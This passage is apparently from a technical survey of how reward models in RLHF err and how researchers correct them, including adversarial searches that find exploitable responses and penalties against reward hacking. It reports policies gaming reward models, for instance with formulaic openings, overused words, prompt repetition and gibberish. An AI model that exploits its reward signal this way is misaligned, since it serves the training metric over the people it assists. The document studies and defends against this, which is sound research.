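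To correct the reward models, the researchers selected training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add that feature to the rejected response. Further training on these pairs reduced the models' average disagreement with people to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the original models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

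The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because the response with the added feature always loses. Every pair pushes the feature's weight down, and none indicates how far it should fall. The researchers also labeled the pairs by assuming the feature was bad, rather than by asking raters.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs labelled as ties. It takes two answers, attaches them to a question that neither one addresses, and trains the reward model to score them equally. In the linear example, both answers then have the same correctness, so the score difference is d = w · (f₁ − f₂). If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, the training objective is

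½ log σ(d) + ½ log σ(−d)

which is highest at d = 0. Ties therefore push w towards zero whether it starts out positive or negative. A deep network can also learn to reward lists only when their content is relevant, which is what the method aims for.

Matched pairs can correct a shared error because their labels contradict it, but someone has to suspect the feature behind the error first. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench stayed about the same after the correction. They didn't report training a policy against the corrected models, so their results don't show whether optimization would exploit a different feature.

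### Searching for failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for failures without choosing features in advance. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very poorly. After putting both scores on the same scale, they maximized

target model's score − 10 × second model's score

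with 8 and 12 as alternative multipliers, while requiring the target's score to exceed its average for the starting policy.

In a simulated test, the two reward models started from the same Llama model and learned from the same labels, differing only in the order of their training data. For all 128 test prompts, the search found a response that the target scored above average but a gold reward model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Ordinary RLHF produced such a response for only 1.3% of prompts, even when run three times as long as needed for the best results. Two nearly identical training runs can therefore leave a reward model with severe errors that ordinary optimization seldom reaches.

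The search also found failures in three leading public reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. For each model, human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the failures they checked.

The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response preferred over a discovered failure. After two rounds of searching and retraining, the search no longer succeeded. With real preference data, RLHF against the resulting reward models kept improving on the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as usual. Despite this difference, RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Training took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

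This method is poorly suited to finding shared errors. In the test case, if the target gives B 4 points and the second model gives it 2.5, the search objective is 4 − (10 × 2.5) = −21. A response with scores of 1 and −1 gets 11, so the search favours it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate. Having people label the responses that every model scores highly would address this but require more human work.

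### Checks that don't use preferences

For some tasks, a program can check a response by running tests on code or comparing a maths answer with a known solution. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, 44 test problems had a correct answer among the candidates. An exact check would have found a correct answer for all 44, while the best aggregation rules found one for only 13. Such checks are mainly useful during training, because developers seldom have the solution to a user's question in advance.

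An exact check corrects errors the reward models share, but only in what it covers. It would reject B because B is only half right, however highly the reward models scored it. It doesn't determine the rest of the reward. Two correct answers that differ only in formatting both pass, and a check on the final answer also passes a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

Tasks such as counselling and creative writing have no exact check. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used language models as a substitute. Every five steps of policy training, one language model read 32 of the policy's responses with their reward scores. It looked for recurring behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour wrongly, and wrote a penalty for at most one of them. A smaller language model checked every response against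 the current penalties, and the reward became

r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalized behaviours in y)

The researchers trained a policy with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each task and used external benchmarks to estimate its true quality:

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
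| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With penalties, the policies scored lower on the reward model but higher on the benchmarks. Without them, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay" by the end of training, and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the behaviours the method had found did not prevent reward hacking, and penalties still gave better results.

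The penalties can catch an error that every member of an ensemble makes, because they don't depend on disagreement between reward models. But a language model has to detect the problem, and language models share many errors. No rater confirms that a penalized behaviour is bad. A fixed deduction also has to be larger than the error it offsets. In the test case, B would still score higher than A after losing half a point.

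### The KL penalty

The KL penalty requires no new information about the reward. In the exact RLHF solution, a two-point reward lead raises a response's odds by the same factor whether thousands of comparisons support the lead or it comes from an arbitrary weight on formatting. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the effects of shared errors and real improvements equally.

The best penalty strength also depends on the reward model. In the T5 summarization experiments, the best tested penalty was λ = 0.1 for policies trained against the smallest reward models and 0.01 for those trained against the largest. Identifying these values required an outside measure of quality. A penalty can also be too weak to matter. Wolf and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001, so a policy that had moved 200 nats lost only 0.02 points. The collapse in their first round is therefore weak evidence of what would have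 happened under a stronger penalty.

Another weakness is that KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain response once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above every other response. A policy that always produced this response would have a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, from the starting policy. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is 6.9 points, less than the 10 points gained, and the exact solution gives the response a probability of 99.8%. At λ = 1, the probability is about 2%.

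### Pessimistic selection

A different penalty can guarantee a limit on the damage. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting policy's responses, and let

C = the average of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over the new policy's responses

The average error size on the new policy's responses equals the average of (π/π₀) × error size over the starting policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε√C. This bound applies to all errors, including those that all reward models share.

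For best-of-n, the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ derived earlier gives C = n²/(2n − 1), so the limit is about 5.7ε at n = 64 and 64ε at n = 8,192. This limit allows for rare, very large errors, so it grows roughly as √n, much faster than the √(log n) growth of Afrin and Shihab's limit. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the reward best-of-n loses can grow about this fast in the worst case.

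They propose a method that penalizes C directly. It aims for the policy that maximizes the average score minus β(C − 1)/2, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − t) / β)

with the threshold t chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability now rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. With β = 0.5, the overrated one-in-a-million response becomes only 21 times as likely. To apply the method without training a policy, a developer samples n responses, uses their scores to estimate t, and then accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one accepted.

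With a suitable β, the method falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times ε√C, where C is now measured for that policy. Huang and colleagues show that no method using only the starting policy and the reward model's scores can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. They cite a result from Huang, Zhan and colleagues' *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail to achieve the bound for every choice of λ.

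They tested the method on GSM8K, where known answers showed whether each selected response was correct. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percent, relative to the starting policy, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 responses per problem:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 0.87 ± 0.94 |
| Gemma-based, 2 billion | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 5.61 ± 0.92 |
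| Llama-based, 3 billion | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 12.03 ± 0.90 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.12 ± 0.96 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β but did not tune n. Best-of-n with the weakest model improved accuracy at first and did harm only at large n, so a smaller n would have avoided much of the loss.

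The guarantee depends on choosing β to suit ε, and measuring ε requires knowing true quality. The method also doesn't identify which responses are overrated. If the starting policy often writes both A and B, the penalty for shifting probability towards B is small, and B still gains more than A.

### Distance from the training data

A more selective approach lowers the score of a response according to how unfamiliar it is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to best-of-n. It selects the response with the highest value of

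r(x, y) − c · u(x, y)

where u estimates the reward model's uncertainty and c sets the strength of the penalty. An ensemble's spread can serve as u, but it is small wherever the members are wrong in the same way. A measure of distance from the training data can still be large there, so it could limit a shared error even when every reward model agrees.

Distance from a reward model's training data and disagreement among reward models can rank policies in opposite orders. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examined policies trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, at several strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It used the reward model's internal representation to measure how far each policy's responses were from the average of a sample of that model's training data. As the penalty became stronger,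 the responses moved steadily closer to that average, but disagreement within an ensemble of reward models steadily increased.

Uncertainty also predicts extreme failures better than it predicts ordinary quality. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.05 with the gold score for the starting policy's responses, but −0.70 for responses from their adversarial search. Penalizing disagreement on every response may therefore add noise to ordinary training while still helping against the worst responses.

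*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, adjusts the ranges on held-out data so that they contain the observed score at the intended rate, and uses the width of the ranges to moderate policy updates. This calibration is normally reliable only when new responses resemble the held-out ones, and optimization tends to produce responses that don't. *RewardUQ* excludes policy training by design from its comparison of uncertainty methods, so it doesn't show which methods would remain reliable under optimization.

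Even a perfect measure of distance from the training responses would miss features that never differ within a pair. If raters compared heavily formatted answers only with each other, a new heavily formatted answer would be close to the training data, but the comparisons would not determine the weight on formatting. To detect this, an uncertainty estimate has to measure how the compared responses differed, as the coverage formula does, not just how similar a new response is to them.
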